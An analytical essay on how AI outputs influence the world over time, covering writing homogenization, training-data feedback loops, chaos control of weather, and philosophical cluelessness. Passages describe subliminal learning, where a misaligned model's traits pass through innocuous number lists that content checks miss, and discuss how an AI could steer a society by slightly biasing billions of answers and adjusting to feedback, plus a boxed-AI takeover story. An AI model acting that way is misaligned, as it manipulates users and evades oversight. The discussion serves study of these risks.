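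These experiments usually give everyone the same task and the same model, which makes convergence more likely than it would be in ordinary life. Convergence also depends on the model. In a 2023 study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people's essays became less diverse when they wrote with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the untuned GPT-3. Juzek also cites a study of English-language news that found more words typical of language models but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike.

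*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) uses a theoretical model to explain why people who know what they want might still end up with similar results. Because telling an AI exactly what you want takes effort, people with common tastes accept its default, people with less common tastes explain part of what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The results therefore vary less than people's tastes. If the AI is biased in one direction, users correct only part of the bias, because correcting the rest isn't worth the effort. Easier ways of communicating with the AI would reduce both problems.

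Convergence within a field might even help people combine ideas from different fields. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that AI turns specialised knowledge into standard pieces that outsiders can use, if they question and recombine what it gives them. This benefit is a conjecture, while experiments have directly measured the loss of variety, at least for short tasks.

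### How outputs return as training data

People post AI outputs online, where developers collect text to train the next models. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, because such data are cheap. A model's bias can therefore pass to later models, sometimes without any visible trace in the text.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else, then trained a fresh copy on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked the fresh copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, the lists came from a model that had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers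 with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on lists from ordinary models.

The transfer depended on the two models having the same starting point. It generally failed between models of different families, but worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly grew from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change d. For a given input, this changes the output by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is

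d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So a small enough training step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix, so the overlap can be negative.

A verifier who checked only the meaning of each list would find nothing wrong, because the trait isn't in the meaning. A single list probably has very little effect, but the student received thousands from the same teacher, and their slight common tendency added up.

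Early work on training loops suggested a more general decline. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text, which the researchers called model collapse. But developers usually keep their old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to the original data, and the models no longer deteriorated from one generation to the next.

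Estimating an average shows why keeping the data helps. Say each model estimates an average from a batch of data, with a typical random error of ε, and then generates a new batch around its estimate. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up like independent effects, to ε√n after n generations. If the batches accumulate instead, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so its error counts as ε/i. The average squared error is then

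ε²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64ε²,

however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression.

The same calculation gives a less reassuring result for a shared bias. If every model's output differs from its training data by b in the same direction, replacing the data moves the average by b each generation. Accumulating the data slows the drift, which then totals b(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). This is only about 6.5b after a thousand generations, but it grows without limit. To stop the drift, developers have to keep adding real data. If half of every new batch is real, the drift levels off at b.

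This remedy assumes that the real data come from people the models have not influenced. Yakura and colleagues doubt that human language is still independent of the models, because people have started to talk like them.

### Two models of the feedback loop

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model both halves of the loop together. People pass errors to one another and receive some from an AI, which then retrains on what people believe. With e for the average distortion in people's beliefs and q for the distortion in the AI's output, the next round's values are

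e′ = me + cq

q′ = (1 − γ)e + γq.

Here γ is the weight that retraining gives to old data. The other two coefficients are

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and c = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ),

where δ is the share of errors that people correct or forget each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from the AI, α is how much social sharing magnifies errors, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a filter removes.

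The errors die out if the spectral radius of this pair of equations is below 1, and grow if it is above 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which e and q eventually shrink or grow in each round, like the 0.8 for the street that clears itself. Working out when it equals 1 shows that errors die out if m + c is less than 1.

Suppose people correct a fifth of their errors each round, get a quarter of their information from an unfiltered AI, and magnify errors by 10% when they share them. Then m is 0.66, c is 0.2, and their sum is 0.86. If the AI starts with a distortion of 1, people start with none, and γ is 1/2, people's distortion rises to 0.2 and then 0.23 before it declines, eventually by about 9% a round. If the AI instead made the same error q every round, as a model with a fixed bias would, people's distortion would settle at cq/(1 − m), or about 0.59q.

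Bos and Bosi warn that heavier reliance on AI calls for stronger filtering, but their basic equations don't support this for a society that would be stable without AI. In such a society, α(1 − δ) is less than 1, so m is less than 1 − μ. Since c is less than μ, m + c is below 1 even without a filter. Relying on the AI adds its errors but also replaces some of the gossip that magnifies errors.

Errors can grow from round to round in an extension of the model, where people check less when AI content is more common or less accurate. If the share of errors they correct falls from 20% to 5% in the example, m + c rises to 1.02, and errors grow by about 1.5% a round. Filtering out a tenth of the AI's errors would be enough to stop the growth.

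*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) also centers on a loss of human effort, but there the cause is an AI that gives good advice. In the paper's model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. A person who studies investing, for instance, learns about her own needs and also adds a little to what everyone knows about bonds. If an AI tells her what to buy, she has less reason to study. Her decision may improve, but the community loses her small contribution, which she had no reason to consider.

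General knowledge also makes further study more worthwhile, so a decline in it can discourage study and lead to further decline. If people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives, the model can settle with either plenty of general knowledge or none. More accurate AI advice makes the second outcome easier to reach, and beyond a certain accuracy no other outcome is possible. Acemoglu and colleagues find that deliberately making the AI's personal advice less precise can prevent the collapse, and that better sharing of human knowledge always helps.

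The two models imply nearly opposite ways of treating the AI. A proof that limits the error in each answer would help in Bos and Bosi's model, where the AI does harm by spreading errors. It could make matters worse in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where every answer can be accurate and still slightly reduce what the person contributes to everyone else. Both models are theoretical, and the second comes from a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. There is some evidence for the first step of the second model. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, dropped by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to a study that Ghafouri cites. But a count of posts can't show whether the programmers who left also learned less.

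## Outputs chosen for their distant effects

All the outputs discussed so far influence the distant future as a by-product. The medical assistant tells the woman to take her antibiotic with food because that is good advice, and it would say the same whatever the wind and traffic were doing that day. Whether her late bus brings rain to Leeds or prevents it depends on countless details of the air that have no bearing on the assistant's answer, so the distant effects cancel out in the probabilities. They would no longer cancel if a system knew those details and chose its words to bring about a particular outcome.

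### Reading a digit before changing it

The doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, drops the first binary digit of x at every step. After 20 steps, x is below one half exactly when the 21st digit of the starting value was 0. Adding 2⁻²¹ (about half a millionth) to the starting value always flips that digit. Suppose an output either adds this amount or adds nothing, and the system that produces it has no information about the digit. Then x is equally likely to end up in either half whether or not the amount is added, so the expected influence is zero.

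Now suppose the system reads the digit first, and its goal is for x to end up below one half. It adds 2⁻²¹ if the digit is 1 and does nothing if the digit is 0, so x always ends up below one half. Compared with always doing nothing, this changes the result in half of all cases, each time in the intended direction. Realised influence and expected influence are both 1/2. A bystander who can't see the digit would calculate the same figures, because she can predict the result without knowing which nudge the system will pick.

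This is consistent with the results on mixing, which imply that any fixed nudge leaves the average outcome over all possible starting conditions unchanged but don't cover a nudge that varies with those conditions.

Selection of this kind is easy to miss in the records. Since x ends up below one half in both the nudged and the unnudged cases, a statistician who compares them finds no difference. She needs another baseline, such as a period in which a coin toss decides whether to nudge.

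A system that can also choose the size of the nudge can aim for a particular state rather than just one half of the interval. Twenty doublings stretch a range of one millionth over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so for any state, some nudge within that range leads to it 20 steps later. But the doublings also multiply the error in the system's estimate of x by about a million.

| Steps ahead | Range of nudges needed | Error in x that still allows a landing within 0.01 |
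|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 1 in 100 thousand |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

A thousandfold gain in knowledge buys just ten more steps, however much the system knew before. In general, a system that knows the state to within η and wants to land within Δ of its target can aim ahead by about

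t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/η).

This is the formula for the growth of a small difference, where the starting difference is the error in the system's knowledge. If Lorenz's 1969 argument is right, better knowledge helps even less in the atmosphere, because each improvement extends the range of prediction by less than the last.

Partial knowledge gives partial control. If the system guesses the digit correctly with probability q, x ends up below one half with probability q, and the expected influence is q − 1/2. The same reasoning applies to Christiano's hurricane, which happens if an odd number of independent events come out yes. An AI that controls one of the events and wants to prevent the hurricane has to guess whether the number of other events that come out yes is odd or even. Its best guess is right with probability

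1/2 + 1/2 × |1 − 2p₁| × |1 − 2p₂| × |1 − 2p₃| × …

where the product covers all the events it doesn't control. With 99.9% confidence about each of a hundred such events, it would guess right 91% of the time. With a million, it would do practically no better than a coin toss.

### Small pushes, repeated

A single nudge can't correct the errors that grow after it, so physicists who control chaotic systems measure and correct repeatedly. Under the doubling map, 1/3 goes to 2/3 and 2/3 goes back to 1/3, but any deviation from this cycle doubles at every step. Suppose someone measures x at each step with an error of at most 0.001 and subtracts the deviation she measures. The remaining deviation is at most 0.001, which grows to at most 0.002 by the next measurement, so no later correction has to exceed 0.003. She can hold the cycle forever, though measurements this accurate would be useless for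 aiming a single nudge ten steps ahead. The deviation could reach 0.032 if she measured only every fifth step, and she would lose the cycle if she measured only every tenth.

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system passes close to many repeating cycles but never settles on one, because the cycles are unstable. Their controller waits until the system comes near the chosen cycle. At each pass, it then changes one of the system's parameters slightly, so that the next pass falls on the line along which the system approaches the cycle by itself. The method requires only a record of how the system behaves near the cycle, not equations for the system. Later that year, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used it on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field. Small changes to the field made the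 swaying regular.

Waiting for the system to come close enough to the cycle can take a long time. In the doubling map, someone limited to corrections of up to 0.003 would wait more than a hundred steps on average. Aiming for the cycle, which researchers call targeting, takes about eight steps, because after eight doublings a nudge of up to 0.003 in either direction can move x anywhere in the interval. She still has to keep measuring and correcting on the way. NASA had already done something similar in the early 1980s, when it used small burns of leftover fuel to send an old solar-wind probe to a comet. The combined gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun made the probe's path very sensitive to such pushes, and flight controllers tracked it and adjusted its course along the way.

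### Keeping a simulated system on one wing

Attempts to control real storms have had little success. In Project Stormfury, which ended in 1981, American researchers seeded hurricanes with silver iodide but never established that this weakened them. Research on using chaos to control the weather has so far taken place in simulations.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used Lorenz's 1963 equations as a stand-in for the weather. The system circles on one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular times. The aim was to keep it on one wing. The controller's only information about the system's state is a measurement with random errors every eight time steps (a full loop takes about 75), which it uses to update three forecasts. If any forecast switches wings, the controller compares it with one that stays and uses the difference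 to set the direction of a small push. It repeats the push at every step until the next measurement.

Pushes as small as about 3% of the typical measurement error could work. A push of 0.05 was about a tenth of the distance that the controlled system moved in one step. Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials at each setting, each lasting 1,000 rounds of measurement. When the forecasts looked far enough ahead, the system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time, according to Physics World. Forecasts shorter than two and a half loops rarely succeeded, because a switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop. Pushes of 0.02 were usually too weak, but larger pushes did not always work better.

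Pushes in random directions were ineffective. Only pushes that depended on the system's state kept it where the controller wanted it, which is a simple example of the difference between accident and selection.

Repeating the pushes also mattered. Small pushes succeeded much less often when Miyoshi and Sun left out those that had not prevented a predicted switch by themselves. Together, those pushes had been moving the system towards safer parts of the wing. Repetition also allowed control to last longer than a single forecast. In the most successful settings, each forecast covered about four loops, but a successful trial kept the system on its wing for more than a hundred.

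Later studies varied the method. In *Reducing manipulations in a control simulation experiment based on instability vectors*, Ouyang, Tokuda and Kotsuki (2023) adjusted the size of each push to how unstable the system was at the time. This cut the number of interventions by about 40% and the total size of the pushes by about 20%. They also started 400 trials from different points and found that control usually failed if it began when the system was already about to switch. In *Unsupervised neural network for dynamics control under chaotic regime*, Salles, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to combine measurements with forecasts and achieved similar or better control. They also explained that false alarms do no harm because the system would often have switched soon after the forecast ended.

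Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, showed that small pushes could prevent extreme events in a system with more variables, even when the controller observed only some of those variables. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) introduced a method that treats the desired future as a measurement. The controller calculates which present state would lead to that future and pushes the system toward that state.

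Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this method on a tropical cyclone in a realistic weather model. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the air just above the sea. The team tested six settings that confined the intervention to different degrees. In the more tightly confined ones, the controller removed vapour about 250 km from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in every setting except the narrowest. They simulated only one storm, so nobody yet knows how often the method would succeed.

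These interventions were far larger than the flap of a wing. Each could be confined to less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier scheme to cool the sea. But evaporation within that area would have to fall by 25–50%, and the best place to intervene kept moving. The controller also received hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity from points 10 km apart, a much denser network than any that exists over the ocean.

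### When errors come in from outside

Weather forecasters make one chaotic system follow another when they correct their simulated atmosphere with observations of the real one. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) treats weather control as the reverse problem, correcting the real atmosphere so that it follows a desired simulation. Miyoshi hopes that this will lead to control beyond the limit of prediction. The two problems don't match perfectly, because in Lorenz's 1963 system a controller can succeed by pushing only the variable z, but a forecaster who observes only z loses track of the state.

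In *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, Sawada (2026) points out that forecasters have to change their simulated atmospheres substantially to keep them in line with the real one, and that nobody can change the real atmosphere on that scale. Sawada therefore considers the more modest aim of keeping one region close to a desired path for a limited time.

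Suppose that devices inside the region make deviations from the desired path shrink at a rate γ. Outside, deviations grow at the usual rate λ, and they leak in with strength b. If the deviations start at e_in inside the region and e_out outside it, strong control keeps the inside deviation below its starting size for about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)e_in / (b·e_out)].

Once γ is much larger than λ, the time again grows only logarithmically with the devices' effectiveness. Making them ten times as effective adds only (ln 10)/λ, or 3.3 days if deviations double every day. Sawada tested this kind of correction on 100 pairs of simulated chaotic patterns. Enough devices spread over the whole area could make one pattern follow the other. The same devices confined to a small square held the deviations down only briefly, and they worked best when the desired pattern differed from the actual one mainly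 inside the square. So repeated correction can hold off exponential growth indefinitely, but only if it reaches the places where new errors arise.

Finding the right disturbance is also difficult. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed disturbances, but notes that computing the best time, place and size in a full model of the atmosphere isn't practical. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searches in learned weather models instead, because they run much faster. The results may be misleading, since those models tend to get the growth of small differences wrong. The Japanese government's Moonshot programme, which partly funded Miyoshi and Sun, is looking for ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

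### Could an AI aim that far ahead?

The AI in Yudkowsky's story about the sneeze and the hurricane can only answer yes or no. If it has to answer truthfully, it can't choose its answer, and the hurricane's disappearance is an accident that it foresees. If it could answer either way, it could decide whether the hurricane strikes Florida, though a single yes or no lets it choose between only two futures. The same worry came up when Alex Turner, who researches impact penalties, asked for reasons to doubt that they would help. One reply was that AI systems, unlike people, could cause butterfly effects on purpose.

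AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the opposite case in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). It considers a story in which an AI in a sealed box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with machines that can kill everyone. AI Impacts considers such a plan ridiculous because the effect has to pass through a chaotic system somewhere along the chain, and no intelligence could foresee what comes out.

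AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how much greater intelligence can help. People already play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, while a more intelligent player can still do better at chess. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first. Parts of the brain may be like pinball, because small differences in the activity of neurons can grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in less than a second. Over a minute, they can grow by a factor of at least e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. To choose a word for its effect on such activity a minute later, an AI would have to know the state of the listener's brain at least 10²⁶ times more precisely than the effect it wanted to produce, and no instrument could measure that. But AI Impacts accepts that much of what people do is predictable, since not everything in the brain is chaotic and chaotic activity can have stable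 averages.

Critics reply that an agent can control things it can't predict far ahead. Expert pinball players, for example, stop the ball on a flipper and then send it up a ramp that returns it to them. They avoid the chaotic parts of the table and can keep a ball in play for a very long time. Fusion researchers confine hot plasma, which would otherwise escape almost at once, by constantly adjusting magnetic fields. AI Impacts makes a similar concession about the weather, which it thinks someone could partly control by adjusting the inputs every day.

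AI Impacts has the better argument about single outputs with distant targets. To steer a hurricane with a sneeze, an AI would have to know about nearly all of the billions of other disturbances of about the same size, including those still to come. Wedrifid, who defended Yudkowsky's story, agreed that the difficulty grows exponentially even for a perfect reasoner, and treated the sneeze as a deliberately extreme example. If errors double every day, an AI with knowledge a thousand times more precise than its rivals' could aim ten days further ahead. That would be a large advantage in weather forecasting, but not enough for a plan that takes years.

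An AI can choose outputs for their effects much more easily over short periods. An assistant that could watch the crossing through a camera might time a message so that the woman reached the road just as the driver did. Most of what followed from their meeting would still be an accident, because the assistant could not foresee it. But chaos doesn't stop an AI from planning effects years ahead if they have a predictable direction, like the new source of energy in wedrifid's example.

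When an assistant produces many outputs and gets feedback, the limit on aiming a single output no longer determines how long control can last. A popular assistant holds an enormous number of conversations every day and sees some of the results in people's replies. According to RIKEN iTHEMS's *Taming the Butterfly*, Miyoshi's theory of control could also help researchers study interventions in other chaotic systems, including economies. But a society is at least as open to outside disturbances as Sawada's small square. People talk to one another, read the news and use rival assistants, so an assistant could correct for only a small part of the influences that push them off the desired path.

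An AI that wanted to steer a society would probably gain little from exploiting chaos. It could bias billions of answers slightly in the same direction, and the effects would add up even if it knew none of the details. It could also adjust the bias as it saw the results. The number of outputs and the presence of feedback are therefore more worrying than the cleverness of any one remark. The argument that distant effects disappear from the probabilities is fairly safe for the antibiotic answer, which depends on the woman's question and little else. It doesn't carry over to a system that can observe the omitted variables in detail, or that can see the effects of its outputs and respond to them.

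Training also selects outputs by their results, so selection doesn't require a plan. Suppose developers rewarded an assistant according to how well its users were doing a month later. Answers that tend to help people would get more reward on average, so training would favour them. An answer can also change whether it rains on somebody's wedding, but the same answer would bring rain on one occasion and prevent it on another, so over many training examples this effect is noise that the assistant can't learn from. If the assistant received detailed measurements of the air and could act every hour, it might learn to use them as Sawada and colleagues' controller did.

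## Whether unforeseeable effects can be ignored

Nobody can choose an answer about the antibiotic based on what it will do to the world in a hundred years. When the developers decide whether their assistant should answer such questions, they would like to weigh only the benefit to the woman and the risk of a bad reaction. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether it is acceptable to ignore other effects. Their examples are mostly about helping old ladies and giving to charity, but the arguments apply equally well to an AI's output.

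### A bandit's one good deed

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit raiding a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman. This seems to be his one good act that day, but the woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a similar story that may be true. A priest named Max Tremmel reported that his predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, claimed to have saved Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. If he did, Hitler's survival and its consequences also followed from every trivial event that led Kühberger's parents to conceive him when they did.

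Lenman argued against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On this theory, late consequences count as much as early ones. We can foresee perhaps a few years of an act's consequences, but they continue for as long as there are people, so the unforeseeable ones almost certainly determine which act is best. Lenman concluded that consequentialists have next to no idea what they ought to do. He thought that choosing an act for its foreseeable effects would be like choosing one plan for the D-Day landings over another because it would spare a dog a broken leg.

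Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, replies that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. Nobody can refute a sceptic who suggests that we are dreaming, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables. Likewise, distant consequences can matter even if nobody knows what they are. This reply defends consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

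Giving up consequentialism doesn't remove the problem either. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and a theory that forbids causing serious harm may be worse off. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, describes an argument by Mogensen and William MacAskill that such a theory leads to paralysis, because almost anything a person does may eventually lead to serious harm.

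### Why distant effects neither fade nor cancel

In 1903 G. E. Moore suggested that an act's effects become trivial over time, so the immediate effects usually determine which act is better. Smart hoped for the same, comparing an act's effects to fading ripples on a pond. But as Greaves argues, the effects don't fade once an act changes who is born.

Others have hoped that distant effects are large but cancel. Greaves objects that they would have to cancel almost exactly, and independent effects rarely do. Suppose a good deed has a visible benefit of 1 and 10,000 independent distant effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average size of their sum is √(2 × 10,000/π), or about 80, and the sum is exactly zero less than 1% of the time. The deed therefore has a 50.4% chance of making the world better and a 49.6% chance of making it worse. As the number of distant effects grows, both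 figures move closer to 50%.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2006 that the objection applies only to small acts, because a big enough benefit would still stand out against the unforeseeable effects. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, doubts this because bigger acts probably have bigger hidden effects too.

So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that an act will turn out for the best. But each of the 10,000 distant effects averages zero, so the deed's expected benefit is still exactly 1. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies to him similarly that high invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. If the dog's leg were the only known difference between two plans for D-Day, and every other difference were as likely to favour one plan as the other, the planners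 should choose the plan that spares the dog.

### What would have happened otherwise

Greaves assumes that the world is deterministic and that, for any precisely described act, there is a fact about how history would have gone. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) doubts that there is such a fact.

Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub, and someone then tosses a coin. If coin tosses are truly random, Hájek thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, and also false that it would have landed tails, since it might have done either. The same applies to every later lottery and conception.

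Hájek argues that determinism doesn't help. "You go to the pub" covers countless ways of going, and arriving a millisecond later might lead to a different history. Even an exact description of your arrival wouldn't be enough, because in a deterministic world the future follows only from the state of the whole world, and your arrival is a tiny part of that. Hájek also rejects the proposal to keep everything else as it actually was, because either a law of nature or the entire past would have to be different for you to end up in the pub, and there may be many ways to make that change.

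He adds a problem he calls clumsiness. Even if God told you that arriving at the 17th millisecond of a certain second would lead to a wonderful future and arriving at the 18th to a terrible one, you could not control your legs well enough to use the information. Software is less clumsy, since it can time a reply to the millisecond and specify the text exactly. But the text does not determine when the woman reads it or what else is happening in the world at that moment, and "silence" is as vague a baseline as "going to the pub".

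Some philosophers disagree with Hájek and think there is always a definite fact about what would have happened, even if nobody could find it. If Hájek is right, an output's realised influence has no true value until somebody stipulates how to pair the two futures, but its expected influence still has one. Hájek lists probabilities among the possible ways to rescue consequentialism, and one of his examples shows why they matter. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions of people die if it lands heads. It isn't true that billions would die if he connected it, because the coin might land tails. The natural explanation for why he must not do it is that the probability of heads is one half.

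### Equal odds from equal ignorance

Greaves accepts that unforeseeable effects will probably outweigh the foreseeable ones, but she defends ignoring many of them because they make no difference to expected value. Someone could tell a story in which helping an old lady leads, through countless accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Each such story has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her leads to the dictator.

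In symbols, let E₁ and E₂ be two possible distant outcomes with values V(E₁) and V(E₂). Let q be your confidence that helping would lead to E₁ and not helping to E₂, and let q′ be your confidence in the reverse. These possibilities add

(q − q′) × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)]

to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. If q equals q′, the product is zero, however much worse the dictator is than the alternative.

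The step from "no more reason to believe one than the other" to "q equals q′" relies on the principle of indifference, which is the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when our evidence favours none of them. Lenman objected that the principle is false, and many philosophers agree, because it gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

Suppose all you know about a bus is that it takes between 12 and 24 minutes to cover six miles. If every journey time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 18 minutes is 1/2. But those times also mean that its average speed is between 15 and 30 miles an hour, and it takes less than 18 minutes if it averages more than 20. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Neither way of dividing up the possibilities is clearly the natural one. Philosophers call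 this the problem of multiple partitions.

Greaves replies that the problem refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People readily give each side of an unfamiliar coin a probability of 1/2. Medical statisticians often start from an "uninformative" distribution before they look at a trial's results, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly which restricted version is true, but thinks it clearly covers stories as precisely matched as the two about the dictator. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is more pessimistic about defending the principle on its own merits, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

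For many accidental effects, we have a stronger reason than ignorance for the odds we assign. If a process mixes, as the weather probably does, almost any smooth starting distribution leads to the same later odds, so our choice of partition doesn't matter. In the bus example, the chance that the journey takes an even number of milliseconds is 1/2 to within about a millionth, whether we treat all times or all speeds as equally likely. The two assumptions give different odds that the bus is fast, but nearly the same odds for fine details like this one, and a butterfly effect depends on details of this kind.

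### Judging a habit instead of an act

Burch-Brown's reply to Lenman also relies on statistics. Although we can't predict what any single act will lead to, she argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them.

Suppose each act in a pattern brings a visible benefit of 1 along with distant effects that average zero but typically come to 1,000 in one direction or the other. If the acts are independent, the probability that the pattern as a whole does good rises with the number of acts:

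| Number of acts | Probability that the total is positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.04% |
| 1 million | 84% |
| 10 million | 99.9% |

A popular assistant gives ten million answers in much less than a day, so the argument applies better to its developers than to a person who helps old ladies. The argument assumes, as Burch-Brown states, that it makes sense to treat the events as if they followed an underlying probability distribution. She suggests that this works when the small influences on the outcome are numerous and independent, or when their connections cancel out, as with dice and the climate, but says it is hard to specify exactly when they do.

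The table's figures also hold only if the distant effects share no bias like the one in the doctor's visits. If answers did an average of 2 units of unforeseen harm each, ten million of them would almost certainly do harm overall.

### When the reasons do not mirror each other

Greaves thinks no principle of indifference can remove one kind of ignorance, which she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. She uses "simple cluelessness" for cases where each story about how one act could turn out better has an equally plausible counterpart for the other act.

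Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators justify donations to it mainly by the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also affects birth rates, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also lead governments to provide less of it. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children. The argument that the world has too many people and the argument that it has too few rest on different considerations, so we have no grounds for giving them equal weight.

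Friederich links simple and complex cluelessness to two kinds of cause. A sensitive cause produces its effect only in very particular circumstances, as when helping the old lady brings about a certain person's birth. An insensitive cause produces its effect in a wide range of circumstances, as flipping a light switch does. Sensitive causes usually leave us with simple cluelessness, because so many other details matter just as much. Complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive causes, because we have reason to expect an effect only when the mechanism is fairly dependable.

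The match isn't perfect. In one of Friederich's examples, Alice is hurrying to catch a boat when the road forks, and nothing indicates which way leads to the harbour. Her ignorance is simple, even though her choice has a dependable effect on whether she catches the boat.

He also thinks Greaves's requirement for simple cluelessness is too strict. Helping the old lady makes it more likely that five years from now you will be her friend or will have fallen in love with her son, so the odds of such things are not exactly equal whether you help or not. He therefore asks only that there be no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better than the other's. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

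Even if the boundary is blurred, we can make progress on a case like the bednets. Friederich says that people can investigate dependable side effects one at a time. The evaluator GiveWell has considered whether the nets breed resistant mosquitoes, undercut local sellers, lead to unequal treatment in the communities that receive them, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit. Friederich also points out that the overpopulation catastrophes some writers predicted in the 1940s and 1960s have not happened on the expected scale. Such work reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, so we still need a rule for deciding when the reasons conflict.

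### More than one probability at once

Greaves considers a sceptic who sees no special problem in complex cases. On this view, a rational person settles on a credence (a degree of confidence expressed as a probability) for each possibility and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Mogensen objects that a single precise number would misrepresent how little we know about the indirect effects of bednets.

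The alternative is to represent a person's state of mind by the set of all probability functions that her evidence allows. Each function gives an act its own expected value, so the act has a range of values instead of one. Mogensen then considers what he calls the maximality rule, which says that she should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. An act is permissible as long as no alternative has a higher expected value under every function.

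Mogensen applies the rule to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that, on plausible assumptions about our evidence, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both takes our uncertainty about the long run seriously and supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He doesn't claim, however, that the rule is certainly correct.

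A lack of preference under this rule is different from a tie. Adding a small benefit to one of two exactly equal acts would make it the better choice, but the same addition changes nothing when the acts' ranges overlap widely. Greaves thinks this may help to explain why complex cases are so uncomfortable. The donkey in the fable, which starves between two equally good bales of hay, could sensibly pick either one without unease. She suggests that in complex cases it may be indeterminate which act is permissible, so we want to follow the facts but they don't settle the choice.

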